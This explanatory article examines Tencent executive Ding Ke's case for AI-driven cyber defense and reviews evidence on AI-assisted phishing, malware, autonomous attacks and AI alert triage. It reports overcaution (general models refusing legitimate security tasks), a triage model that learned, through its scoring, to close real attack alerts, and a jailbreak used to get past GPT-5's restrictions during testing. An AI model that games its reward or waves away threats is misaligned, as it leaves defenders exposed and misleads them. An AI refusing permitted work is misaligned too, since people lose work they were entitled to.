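# Ding Ke on AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-driven defense

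## Ding Ke and the argument about AI in cybersecurity

Ding Ke (丁珂) is a Tencent executive who, as a vice-president, spoke for the company on cybersecurity from 2017 or earlier until at least 2023. Tencent, based in Shenzhen, is best known for the messaging app WeChat and for video games, but it also sells security products to other companies. The argument attributed to Ding Ke is that generative AI, which writes text and program code on request, helps attackers, and that defenders should respond with their own AI models adapted to security work.

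Much of an attacker's work is phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into running malware. Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes over a computer. Attackers also look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws they can use to get in. The software's maker can fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to the program, but the patch protects only the customers who install it. A "zero-day" vulnerability has no patch yet. Security tools monitor a company's machines and send an alert when some activity may be an attack, and someone then has to work out which alerts matter.

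Much of this is reading and writing messages, code or logs, which is why large models are relevant. A large model is an AI model that has learned from very large amounts of text, code or other data and can handle many tasks. A security-specialized large model is one that engineers have adapted to security work by training it further or connecting it to security data and tools. Both attackers and defenders can use such models, so the dispute is partly about the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard and costly it is to attack computer systems compared with protecting them.

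### Tencent's security business and Ding Ke's posts

The Tencent Security brochure *产业数字化升级的安全战略官* traces Tencent's security business back to QQ Doctor, a 2006 program that protected Tencent users' personal computers, and to a phone version that followed in 2011. In 2018 Tencent reorganized, merged its security businesses and set out to serve companies as well as consumers. In May 2019 its security arm, Tencent Security, adopted the slogan that is also the brochure's title, roughly "security strategy officer for the digital upgrading of industry".

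Two months later Tencent opened its security platform to corporate customers. Tencent said it had built more than 20 security products with partners, and that these made up 26 percent of its security sales (Ouyang, 2019, *Tencent to open online security platform to companies*). It has since added products to secure AI systems. At a forum in Jinan in September 2026, Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun listed a firewall for applications that run on large models, a security center and a gateway for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), a system that controls staff access to company resources, and a tool that looks for attacks in network traffic (赵, 2026, *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, China Science Daily).

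So Tencent has something to gain if companies conclude that they need AI to defend themselves, which is a reason to give its performance figures less weight than tests by people with nothing to sell. The conclusion could still be right, since a firm that fights attacks every day may well know what works.

Ding Ke was a Tencent vice-president by August 2017, according to a Chinese report republished that month by Mitnick Security, the firm of the former hacker Kevin Mitnick. China Daily used the title "senior vice-president" in 2018 and "vice-president" in 2019, so "senior" was probably a loose translation. The fullest description is in 雷峰网's *腾讯全球数字生态大会* (2023), the technology site Leiphone's running coverage of Tencent's Global Digital Ecosystem Summit in September 2023. It lists Ding Ke as vice-president of Tencent Group and president of Tencent Security.

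It is unclear whether Ding Ke still holds either post at the end of 2026. Zhu Dianjun spoke for Tencent on AI security in Jinan, but that is weak evidence that Ding has left either one. Tencent has many vice-presidents (at least three others spoke at the 2023 summit), and it may have just chosen to send Zhu, who is also its editor-in-chief.

### Ding Ke's statements from 2017 to 2020

Ding Ke made the earliest of these remarks in August 2017, on a panel in Beijing with executives from Visa, the telephone company China Unicom and the power company State Grid. China's Cybersecurity Law had taken effect on June 1. According to the report that Mitnick Security republished, Ding Ke said the law clarified each company's duty to protect its users' property and privacy, and expected the new attention to security to bring more investment and a larger market. Ding Ke also said Tencent would train specialists,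 build up its overall security system, and share data and core technology with others.

A year later, Ding Ke made the broader claim that information security had become a driving force for industrial development and was vital to the functioning of society. In *Regulators urge further security efforts to safeguard network*, Ouyang and Yang (2018) also reported an appeal for government, companies and users to work together to raise awareness of cybersecurity.

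The 2019 version is the most interesting because it gives a reason why security should matter to a company's growth. At the Cyber Security Summit in Beijing that July, Ding Ke called security both the bottom line for companies that seek growth and the ceiling that restricts their development. The first part is easy to accept, since a company that cannot protect its customers' money or data will struggle to keep those customers. The bolder claim is that security is a ceiling, which implies that a company with good products and enough capital will still stop growing once its security is inadequate. That is plausible for an online bank but much less so for a quarry, and Ding Ke offered no evidence for it in the remarks Ouyang quoted.

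The only figure from that event relevant to the idea came from Dowson Tong, the president of Tencent's cloud business. He cited a lending system built with Huaxia Bank, which Tencent claimed had cut borrowers' financing costs by 50 percent. That figure measures the price of credit and doesn't show how many attacks or frauds the system stopped.

In 2019 Ding Ke said that for a company that wanted to go digital quickly, "turning to mature platforms and seeking industry experiences will be the best choice." Ding Ke's advice was more specific at Tencent's summit in September 2020. Ding Ke compared the "industrial internet", Tencent's term for moving ordinary business operations online, to a smart car, and security to its chassis. Ding Ke argued that cloud security had become the main battleground as more of the country's computing moved to the cloud, where companies rent computing power from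 a provider such as Tencent, and that moving to the cloud was therefore the "optimal solution" to the security problems of the digital age. 环球网's *腾讯副总裁丁珂:云安全已成为安全主战场* (2020), a report on the website of the newspaper Global Times, adds that Ding Ke described protecting users on the scale of a billion as Tencent's duty.

The next day Tencent launched a product line to match. According to a second 环球网 report, *CSS聚焦新基建 腾讯发布云原生安全体系 助力客户备战云上“主战场”*, it covered security governance, data, applications, computing and networks for cloud customers.

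A reasonable argument for this advice is that a provider with a billion users sees far more attacks than any single customer does, and can use what it learns from one attack to protect everyone. The argument against it is that customers who all depend on one provider are all affected when it fails. Neither argument depends on AI, and both apply in a slightly different form when the product is a large model.

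### The 2023 speech on large models

Ding Ke's documented statement on the current kind of AI is a keynote from September 8, 2023, given at a summit in Shenzhen where Tencent had opened its own large model, Hunyuan, to business customers the day before. The keynote's headline translates as "rebuild the system for measuring security, to meet the security challenges of the intelligent era". According to 雷峰网's one-sentence summary, which contains no performance figure, Ding Ke explained the opportunities and security challenges that large models bring to the industrial internet.

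According to a separate item that evening, Tencent Security said companies urgently needed to build "digital security immunity" (数字安全免疫力), a more flexible capacity to protect themselves that could expand with the business, and was offering a way to measure security to go with it. The metaphor suggests developing a general ability to withstand attacks instead of buying a separate barrier against each new threat. It does not require a particular technology, and a company could pursue "immunity" with well-trained staff and prompt patches.

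The phrase "security challenges" is also ambiguous. It can mean that criminals will use large models to write phishing messages and malware, or that the models themselves now need protection because they hold sensitive data and outsiders may manipulate them. The argument attributed to Ding Ke depends on the threat from criminals. Tencent's later public position leans towards protecting the models. Most of Zhu Dianjun's 2026 speech, as 赵 reported it, dealt with keeping training data from leaking, checking models' inputs and outputs, and confining AI agents to a "sandbox" where they can do little harm.

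### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Generative AI makes attacks cheaper and faster.** Ding Ke came closest to this in 2023, when speaking of the security challenges of large models, but the published summary mentions neither cost nor speed.
2. **Human security teams cannot keep pace.** This is not among Ding Ke's statements above. The argument needs it, because otherwise companies could simply hire more analysts.
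3. **General large models lack security knowledge.** This too is an addition. Without it, defenders could use the same models as everyone else.
4. **So defenders need security-specialized large models.** The nearest thing in Ding Ke's own words is the 2019 advice to turn to mature platforms, which predates these models.

Others have made parts of this argument. *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* (陈, 李 et al., 2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two universities, starts from the premise that AI-driven attacks are growing more covert and changing quickly. That supports the claim about speed but leaves open whether attacks have become cheaper. Cost may matter more, because a cheap attack is worth trying on victims who previously weren't worth the trouble.

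The simplest support for the claim that human teams cannot keep up is the volume of attacks. *When Vulnerability Attacks Meet Tencent Hunyuan* (2025), by the team behind Tencent's web-protection service EdgeOne, cites a Tencent Cloud report of more than 1.7 billion high-risk attacks on vulnerabilities in 2024, too many to review by hand. But that total covers all such attacks, with or without AI, and volume alone is a reason for automation, not specifically for a large model. A firewall that follows fixed rules also works at machine speed. The case for a large model has to rest on events that fixed rules handle badly, such as a new form of attack or an alert that makes sense only alongside several others.

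The premise about general models is the most likely to go out of date, and it can mean two things. One is that general models don't have enough knowledge of malware, vulnerabilities and attackers' methods, a gap that may close as they improve. The other is that a general model, however well trained, has no information about a given company's network, logs and past incidents. Closing that gap requires access to data and tools, but perhaps no special training. EdgeOne's own project started from Hunyuan, Tencent's model for all kinds of business use, and applied it to identifying attacks. A seller of security models has good reason to blur the two meanings, because a customer whose only problem is access may not need to buy a different model.

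Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the specialized model saves its users more work than it creates. A model that flags every unusual login gives a tired team more alerts to read. And if the problem is that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities within hours of learning about them, a company might gain more from installing patches sooner than from better detection of break-ins. The strength of these arguments depends first on what attackers have actually managed to do with generative AI.

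## How attackers use generative AI

Generative AI could make attacks cheaper at several steps, such as researching a victim, writing a message, writing malware or breaking into a computer. The evidence is much better for phishing messages than for malware or automated break-ins. Researchers have tested AI-written phishing on thousands of people, but nearly all the evidence on the other two comes from companies that sell AI, security products or both.

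### Phishing

Sending a mass phishing email about an expired password takes almost no effort per recipient, with or without AI. Spear phishing, where the attacker researches one person and writes a message to suit them, takes several minutes per victim, so it used to make sense mainly for valuable targets. A large model can do both the research and the writing.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an early trial with 101 participants in four groups. It first appeared in December 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. In the control group, 12 percent clicked on the link. The rate was 54 percent for both emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails with some human help. But if the groups were about equal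 in size, each had only about 25 people, and a measured rate of 54 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35 to 73 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that tailored AI emails get more clicks than the control emails, but weak evidence that AI matches human experts.

In a much larger trial, a human did better than the software. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. Their software wrote some of the emails, using freely available models and a single graphics chip. It searched the web for the recipient's email address, read the first five results, wrote a short profile, and composed an email from a suitable invented sender. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending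 five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails.

| Email | People targeted | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The researcher needed almost 12 hours for those 100 emails. The software produced each one in about 45 seconds for about 3 cents. That works out to about 30 cents per click for the software and about half an hour of skilled work per click for the researcher. Writing by hand still makes sense for an attacker who wants one particular executive, but much less so for one who will take any employee.

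Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. The web search had found nothing about most people who received a generic email, and these people may differ from their colleagues in other ways too. Only about 300 people in each generic group had a public profile. Their click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent, depending on the email and on how much information about them was online, compared with 6.3 to 12.7 percent for the tailored emails. Among people with public profiles, the effect looks closer to a doubling, though the comparison groups are small.

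Other features of the trial may have made the attacks look more or less effective than real ones. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were weaker than commercial ones, so real attackers might do better. But the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. This may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to the attacks. Victims who click may also still refuse to type in a password.

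The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on a tailored email. The emails written for them kept less of the detail in their profiles and drifted further from the subject. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers. The odds of a participant choosing to open the link rose by 28 percent with each added level of workplace detail, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so the study measured what they said they would do. Still, both results suggest that accurate details help an attacker more than a large number of details.

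AI may save even more labor in scams that depend on long conversations. In romance-baiting, scammers build up a victim's trust before asking for money, and today's operations rely on trafficked or coerced workers who each handle dozens of chats. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers had people chat for seven days with an AI agent and with human operators, without telling them which was which. When asked to do a harmless task, 46 percent complied with the AI and 18 percent with the humans. This suggests that AI can do this work without a person, although the study didn't test whether people would send the AI money.

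Spies already use AI to research their targets. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), a regular report from the company's threat intelligence group, described an unidentified group that used Google's Gemini model to look for particular email accounts. Soon afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. The Iranian state-backed group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and used the model to devise a persona the target might respond to. These cases show that attackers find the tools useful, but Google gave no click rates, so it is unclear how many more victims they get by using them.

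### Malware

Attackers can use a model to write code in advance, as ordinary programmers do, or they can build malware that contacts a model while it runs on the victim's machine. Writing code in advance is by far the more established use.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users appeared to be spying for China. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), they used the model to draft phishing emails in several languages and debug their malware, which made them faster and reduced their language errors but gave them no new offensive abilities. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the users' mistakes fit it. They left implausible contact details in their email signatures, and they discussed encryption in depth but then used a simple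 fixed key.

Later cases make this harder to generalize. In 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analyzed logs and configuration files that attackers had left behind while using AI coding tools. One person with little understanding of programming had a model write software to flood websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. A moderately skilled attacker used AI to turn published research on a flaw in web software into a tool that stole passwords and access keys. The tool's target list contained 9,180 machines, and the recovered files held data from 54 of them.

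Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. In one case, AI built and ran a bulk-mail system that failed a standard email authentication check day after day, and much of the AI's work was fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new ability". OpenAI meant new to the world, and compared its model's output with well-documented public techniques. The attacker with the televisions did nothing new in that sense either. But they apparently could not have written the software themselves, so AI gave them a new ability and their victims faced one more attacker. OpenAI's finding about a technically competent group can therefore be correct but leave out an important effect of AI, which is to let less competent people carry out attacks too.

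Malware that calls a model while running is newer and less mature. Google reported its first examples in November 2025 in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) and added HONESTCUE in February 2026. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) discussed PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET had found first.

| Malware | What it uses the model for | Status when Google reported it |
|---|---|---|
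| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid detection | Experimental; could not yet break into a device (November 2025) |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing scripts that steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept (November 2025) |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Producing commands that collect documents | In use against Ukraine by a Russian state group (November 2025) |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching a victim's machine for more passwords and keys | In use (November 2025) |
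| HONESTCUE | Writing the part that downloads further malware | Probably proof of concept (February 2026) |
| PROMPTSPY | Reading an Android phone's screen and choosing where to tap | Working malware, with no victim count (May 2026) |

Security software often recognizes malware by its code, so a program that gets fresh code each time is harder to spot. But the fresh code does not necessarily let the malware do anything more. PROMPTSTEAL asked a model how to copy documents into a folder, which any competent programmer could have written into the program. Malware that calls a model is also vulnerable because the service hosting the model can cut the attacker off. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. PROMPTSPY is the more interesting design because a phone's screen changes with every app, which a fixed script handles badly.

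Attackers have meanwhile found a cruder way to hide malware with AI, by padding it with harmless code. In May 2026 Google described two programs used against Ukrainian organizations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that contained large amounts of this AI-written filler. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, apparently to look like routine administrative software.

### The AI-developed zero-day

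Google's May report also contained the best evidence up to then that AI had done more for criminals than speed up their work. Several criminal groups had planned a mass attack using an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability) for a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computers through a web browser. The flaw let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second check in two-factor authentication. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

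Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it didn't think they had used Gemini. The evidence it described came from the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes, and a severity score the model had made up. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

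Google also bases its argument on the kind of flaw, an exception the developer had written in that contradicted the rest of the login check. Traditional scanning tools look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss such mistakes, whereas a large model can analyze the code and detect that it doesn't do what the developer intended. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but doesn't prove it. If Google is right on both counts, the case goes well beyond the efficiency gains that OpenAI described, because the criminals got a way in that nobody had published.

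### Automated attacks

Automation saves attackers time during a break-in. An attacker normally has to scan a network, read the results, choose the next tool and try again when it fails. An AI agent can repeat these steps on many targets at once.

Attackers' use of AI agents advanced quickly in 2026, according to Google's reports. In February, Google said criminals were interested in agents but it had no evidence that they were using them in real attacks. By May, it had found a suspected Chinese group using agent tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. In November, it reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish.

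Google named the system behind that attack exploit_agent. Otto (2026) describes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* how several AI agents compared the code of widely used programs before and after each patch to find the vulnerability it fixed. The system then wrote an exploit and ran it on its own. A company that patches quickly removes most of the system's advantage.

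Google found stolen data on the operators' server, and the choice of victims suggested that they were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organizations the attackers had broken into. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) also promotes the company's own AI defense product, so the company has a commercial interest in the warning.

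Talos, using different evidence, reached a similar conclusion about automation. It described a toolkit called Hephaestus that split an attack among more than a dozen specialized agents and could operate without human control, from gathering information to securing lasting access to a network. The toolkit's operators ran campaigns over several months and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. Another attacker's agent copied the database of an app with more than 1,300 users.

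The same collection includes many failures. One AI assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without a successful login. Another adapted an exploit for a web server and seemed to crash the server repeatedly, but never gained control of it.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote about AI-enabled espionage in November 2025. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, the hackers' activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies link to Russian foreign intelligence. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, they used Claude in a campaign that targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defense organizations. The number of successful break-ins may be much lower.

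It is difficult to estimate from cases like these how common AI-assisted attacks are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, said they were not typical, and, as Martin points out, gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. AI companies also see only the misuse of their own services. OpenAI knew that the suspected Chinese spies had looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a rival's model, but could not tell whether they went ahead. Google sees more because it also investigates break-ins for customers. But exploit_agent ran partly on models hosted on the attackers' own machines, where no AI company could have monitored it.

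Google counted 22 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, which suggests that attacks are getting faster. However, the count includes flaws that people found without AI, and August may have been an unusual month. Exploits that appear quickly also don't always work. After two vulnerabilities in the web programming language PHP were patched on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

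John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. OpenAI found much the same a year earlier, but speed now matters more because an exploit can appear within days of a patch. The automated tools' speed also comes at the expense of stealth. Google's investigators found that the tools leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed, which gives defenders a better chance of noticing them.

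## How security-specialized large models detect and respond to attacks

A large model is too slow and expensive to read everything that happens on a company's network, so cheaper tools discard nearly all of it first. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this filtering in a simulated network modeled on Google's published designs. In one day, about 422,500 events produced 4,732 warning signals, which produced 85 alerts for the model to judge.

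### From a login to a response

If an attacker steals an employee's login session and uses it at night, from an unfamiliar laptop, to reach the company's servers, the login system, the laptop and the servers each log part of the activity. The security system first has to link these records, usually through the employee's account name or the laptop's identifier. Tencent sells a tool for this stage that collects alerts from five of its cloud security products and looks for connections between them, according to Tencent Cloud's *Alarm Center* (2025).

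Filters then check each event. Fixed rules compare it with known attack patterns, and small statistical programs learn what is normal for each employee and flag the new laptop. Neither the laptop nor the late hour proves much alone, so Canale's system combines them. If the employee's current risk is r and a new signal has weight w, the new risk is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Two signals with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.7, which is enough for an alert. The system gives less weight to rules that fire often and halves the risk every six hours, so harmless oddities don't accumulate.

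The large model receives the alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some facts about the employee and the laptop. Many systems also check threat intelligence, meaning records of addresses, files and methods from earlier attacks. Alibaba Cloud's *Threat analysis* (2026) lists threat intelligence as one of four detection engines in one of the company's products. The model then returns a verdict, a confidence level and the events it relied on. In Canale's basic design, a verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert, and all other alerts go to an analyst.

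If the attack looks real, the system may propose a response, such as isolating the laptop. Tencent Cloud's *AI Agent* (2026), the manual for its cloud firewall's assistant, explains how a person approves a response. The assistant lists its proposed changes, and the user must accept or reject the whole list. The list expires after 30 seconds without an answer.

This protects customers when the AI tries to block something harmless, but it is harder to catch the AI dismissing a real threat. A built-in task in the same product downgrades medium- and high-risk alerts that it classifies as having no real impact, without asking anyone first. It labels them "AI Downgrade", so a careful team could review a sample.

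### Ways to specialize a model

To specialize a model in security, engineers can train it further or give it better information. Further training on security text mainly adds knowledge. *RedSage* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that was trained on 11.8 billion tokens, or word fragments, of security material. It beat comparable models by up to 5.59 points on security tests. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) turned a smaller, expert-vetted collection into synthetic training data. Average scores rose by 13.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have gained less because it already had more security knowledge, though two models are weak evidence.

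Engineers can also train a model for a particular task by fine-tuning it on examples with correct answers, or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results that a program can check. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites a 4-billion-parameter model trained in both ways to gain higher privileges on Linux machines. It succeeded 95.8 percent of the time, within 1.7 points of the far larger Claude Opus 4.6.

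It is harder to design a good reward for judging alerts. Canale fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on types of attack that were missing from its training, and it wrongly closed 36 percent of the alerts about them. After reinforcement learning, this rose to between 43 and 86 percent across six training runs. Canale suspects that the scoring caused the increase. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. Under those rules, closing an alert has the higher expected score whenever the chance of an attack is below 40 percent, which is far too high a threshold for a security team.

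Retrieval and tools supply facts that the model never learned. A retrieval system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's instructions. When researchers asked GPT-5.1 how to respond to the LockBit ransomware, it gave generic advice about isolating machines and checking backups. With retrieval, it found a government advisory on LockBit and recommended offline backups. Tools let the model search logs. In Canale's simulation, tools raised the share of attacks that reached analysts from 30 to 47 percent, but false alerts also rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Retrieval and tools also work with general models.

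### Tencent's system for web attacks

Tencent's EdgeOne team wrote in April 2025 that it started by prompting the company's large Hunyuan model to examine web requests step by step. One request had a search field full of encoded text. The model decoded it and found commands to contact an outside server, whose domain led to a malicious address. Another request contained database commands that would have set off a simple rule, but the model recognized it as an ordinary product search.

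The large model was too slow for EdgeOne's traffic, so the team used the large model's judgments to train three models with 3 billion parameters each: a small Hunyuan, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The training set had only 7,000 entries, and the team used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The three models vote on each request. Hunyuan did best on three of five attack types. The team said that voting worked better than the single models and nearly as well as the large one, but published no scores for either comparison.

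It reported accuracy above 99 percent and a false positive rate of 0.4 percent on BlazeHTTP, a public test with more than 33,000 samples. These figures are for the "strict mode" of EdgeOne's vulnerability protection. They probably measure the existing product rather than detection with large models, which the same article describes as still in development. They also don't include the share of attacks it caught. Accuracy counts all correct answers together, so if most samples are harmless, a tool can miss many attacks and still score 99 percent.

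In a September 2026 speech reported by 赵, Zhu Dianjun said that Tencent's firewall for large models checks for malicious instructions, abuse of computing power and unauthorized access to other software. Tencent also authorizes an agent's tools one by one, records what the agent does, and checks add-ons from other companies. Zhu presented even the network-traffic tool as part of protecting AI agents, and the speech as reported contained no performance figures, so it is little help in judging how well Tencent's models catch other attacks.

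### Qi-Anxin's claim of 60 times human efficiency

Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the Chinese security company Qi-Anxin, said its QAX-GPT model was more than 60 times as efficient as people at judging alerts and close to an intermediate-level expert in ability, according to Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises fight AI hackers with robotic guardians* (2024). At the product's launch, the company said that its false alarm rate was nearly half that of a person and that it missed 5 percent as many attacks as a person did, as Chen reported in *QAX-GPT Security Robot goes on sale for the whole industry* (2024).

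Neither report gives the human error rates, but *SIR-Bench* (2026) provides a rough baseline. Experienced analysts catch about 85 to 90 percent of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. If Qi-Anxin's analysts were similar, its model would have missed fewer than 1 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of harmless alerts. That would be a remarkable detection rate for 2024, but neither report specifies which alerts the company used.

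The figure of 60 also seems to leave out the time people spend checking the answers. In its terms of use for QAX-GPT, Qi-Anxin warns that the output is for reference only and tells customers to verify it. In a hypothetical case, an analyst needs ten minutes per alert and the model needs ten seconds, so the model is 60 times as fast. If the analyst then spends two minutes checking each answer, the whole process is less than five times as fast as before.

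### Why most alerts can be false

Because attacks are rare, even a tool with a tiny false positive rate can produce mostly false alerts. A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its tool catches 99 of those attacks. The tool's precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
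| 0.4% | 99 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

The top row uses the rate EdgeOne reported, though its customers' traffic may be very different from the traffic assumed here. At five minutes per alert, the tool in the second row creates about 92 hours of work a day and the tool in the third row about 17. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 99 would barely change the precision.

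The mix of events in a test matters just as much. In *NSFGPT VS DeepSeek* (2025), the Chinese security company NSFOCUS compared its own NSFGPT with the general model DeepSeek-R1 on 225 real attacks and 75 false alarms. NSFOCUS reported that DeepSeek caught every attack but also flagged 41 of the false alarms. Its precision was still 85 percent, because three-quarters of the test events were attacks. On a real network, a tool that flagged more than half of all harmless events would be useless.

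To make a claim checkable, a vendor must publish the detection rate, the false positive rate, and how many attacks and harmless events the test contained. Customers can then estimate the precision on their own networks. They also need to know where the events came from and whether the tool's training data included those types of attack. A claim about speed should include the time people spent checking the tool's output.

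### Independent tests

Meng, Tang and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. Threat hunting means searching for attackers and working out how to stop them. Their benchmark has 30 tasks and 452,293 samples from 23 sources. They tested eight general models and three security-specialized ones with 7 billion parameters each: Lily-Cybersecurity, DeepHat and SevenLLM. The table shows scores out of 100 on the five response tasks, where every model followed the same structured workflow.

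| Task | Best specialized model (7 billion parameters) | Gemma-3 (27 billion) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a response plan | 67.2 | 78.8 | 92.7 |
| Adjusting security settings | 80.1 | 75.5 | 91.0 |
| Writing a patch | 63.4 | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Suggesting a patching tool | 77.7 | 81.2 | 98.2 |
| Finding relevant advisories | 78.8 | 74.0 | 93.6 |

GPT-5.1 scored highest by a wide margin. Gemma-3, a general model about four times the size of the specialized ones, beat the best of them on three tasks and lost to it on two. The workflow, which split each task into steps and included retrieval, also made a large difference. On security settings, SevenLLM scored 43.9 with five worked examples in the prompt and 80.1 with the workflow.

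These tasks start from information about a known threat. Investigating a real incident from raw files is harder. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues gave 11 general models 229 questions about 25 incidents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, correctly answering an average of about 82 percent of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. An early mistake, such as failing to extract a malicious file, often made later answers wrong.

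Deciding which alerts to dismiss is closer to what Tencent and Qi-Anxin sell. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested large models on this task with 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. Five common ways of using a large model missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts. The models often searched for related activity, found nothing and took that as evidence that the alert was harmless. Asking a model to review its own work made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

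The researchers then had one AI agent argue against the proposed decision and another judge the dispute. This cut the share of attack alerts the system missed to 3.1 percent and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, did almost as well in the same setup.

But the test is easier than it looks. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2 percent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody would have known this in advance, but it means the result may not carry over to networks where attacks look more like normal work.

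Canale's simulation had more varied attacks, and its results were worse. When Gemini 4 judged every alert, it removed about 90 percent of the false ones but also hid 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had found. A better design sent the riskiest alerts straight to people and caught 61 percent of all attacks, with 5.8 false alerts a day. It caught only 17 percent of the attacks whose types were absent when Canale tuned the rules. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which lacked most of the context available in the simulation, Canale's systems found the test attackers only once within the allowed number of false alerts.

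### Specialized models against the best general ones

Specialized models usually outperform general models of the same size, but the best general models of 2026 are much larger. Meng and colleagues' results suggest that these larger models outperform specialized ones, at least those with 7 billion parameters. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues the opposite, but for finding vulnerabilities.

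The vendors' own comparisons don't settle whether specialized models outperform general ones either. NSFGPT scored 98 percent accuracy against DeepSeek-R1's 86, but NSFGPT's vendor designed the test, which dates from February 2025. QAX (2025), the name Qi-Anxin uses in English, announced that its newer model had topped a security leaderboard ahead of GPT-4 and Llama-3.1, both more than a year old by then. A fairer test would compare a large specialized model with a current general one, using the same logs and tools.

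The distinction between general and security-specialized models is also blurring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a leading general model adapted for security work and open only to approved users. Special access can be useful in itself, since general models sometimes refuse legitimate security tasks. Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, to make GPT-5 finish their test.

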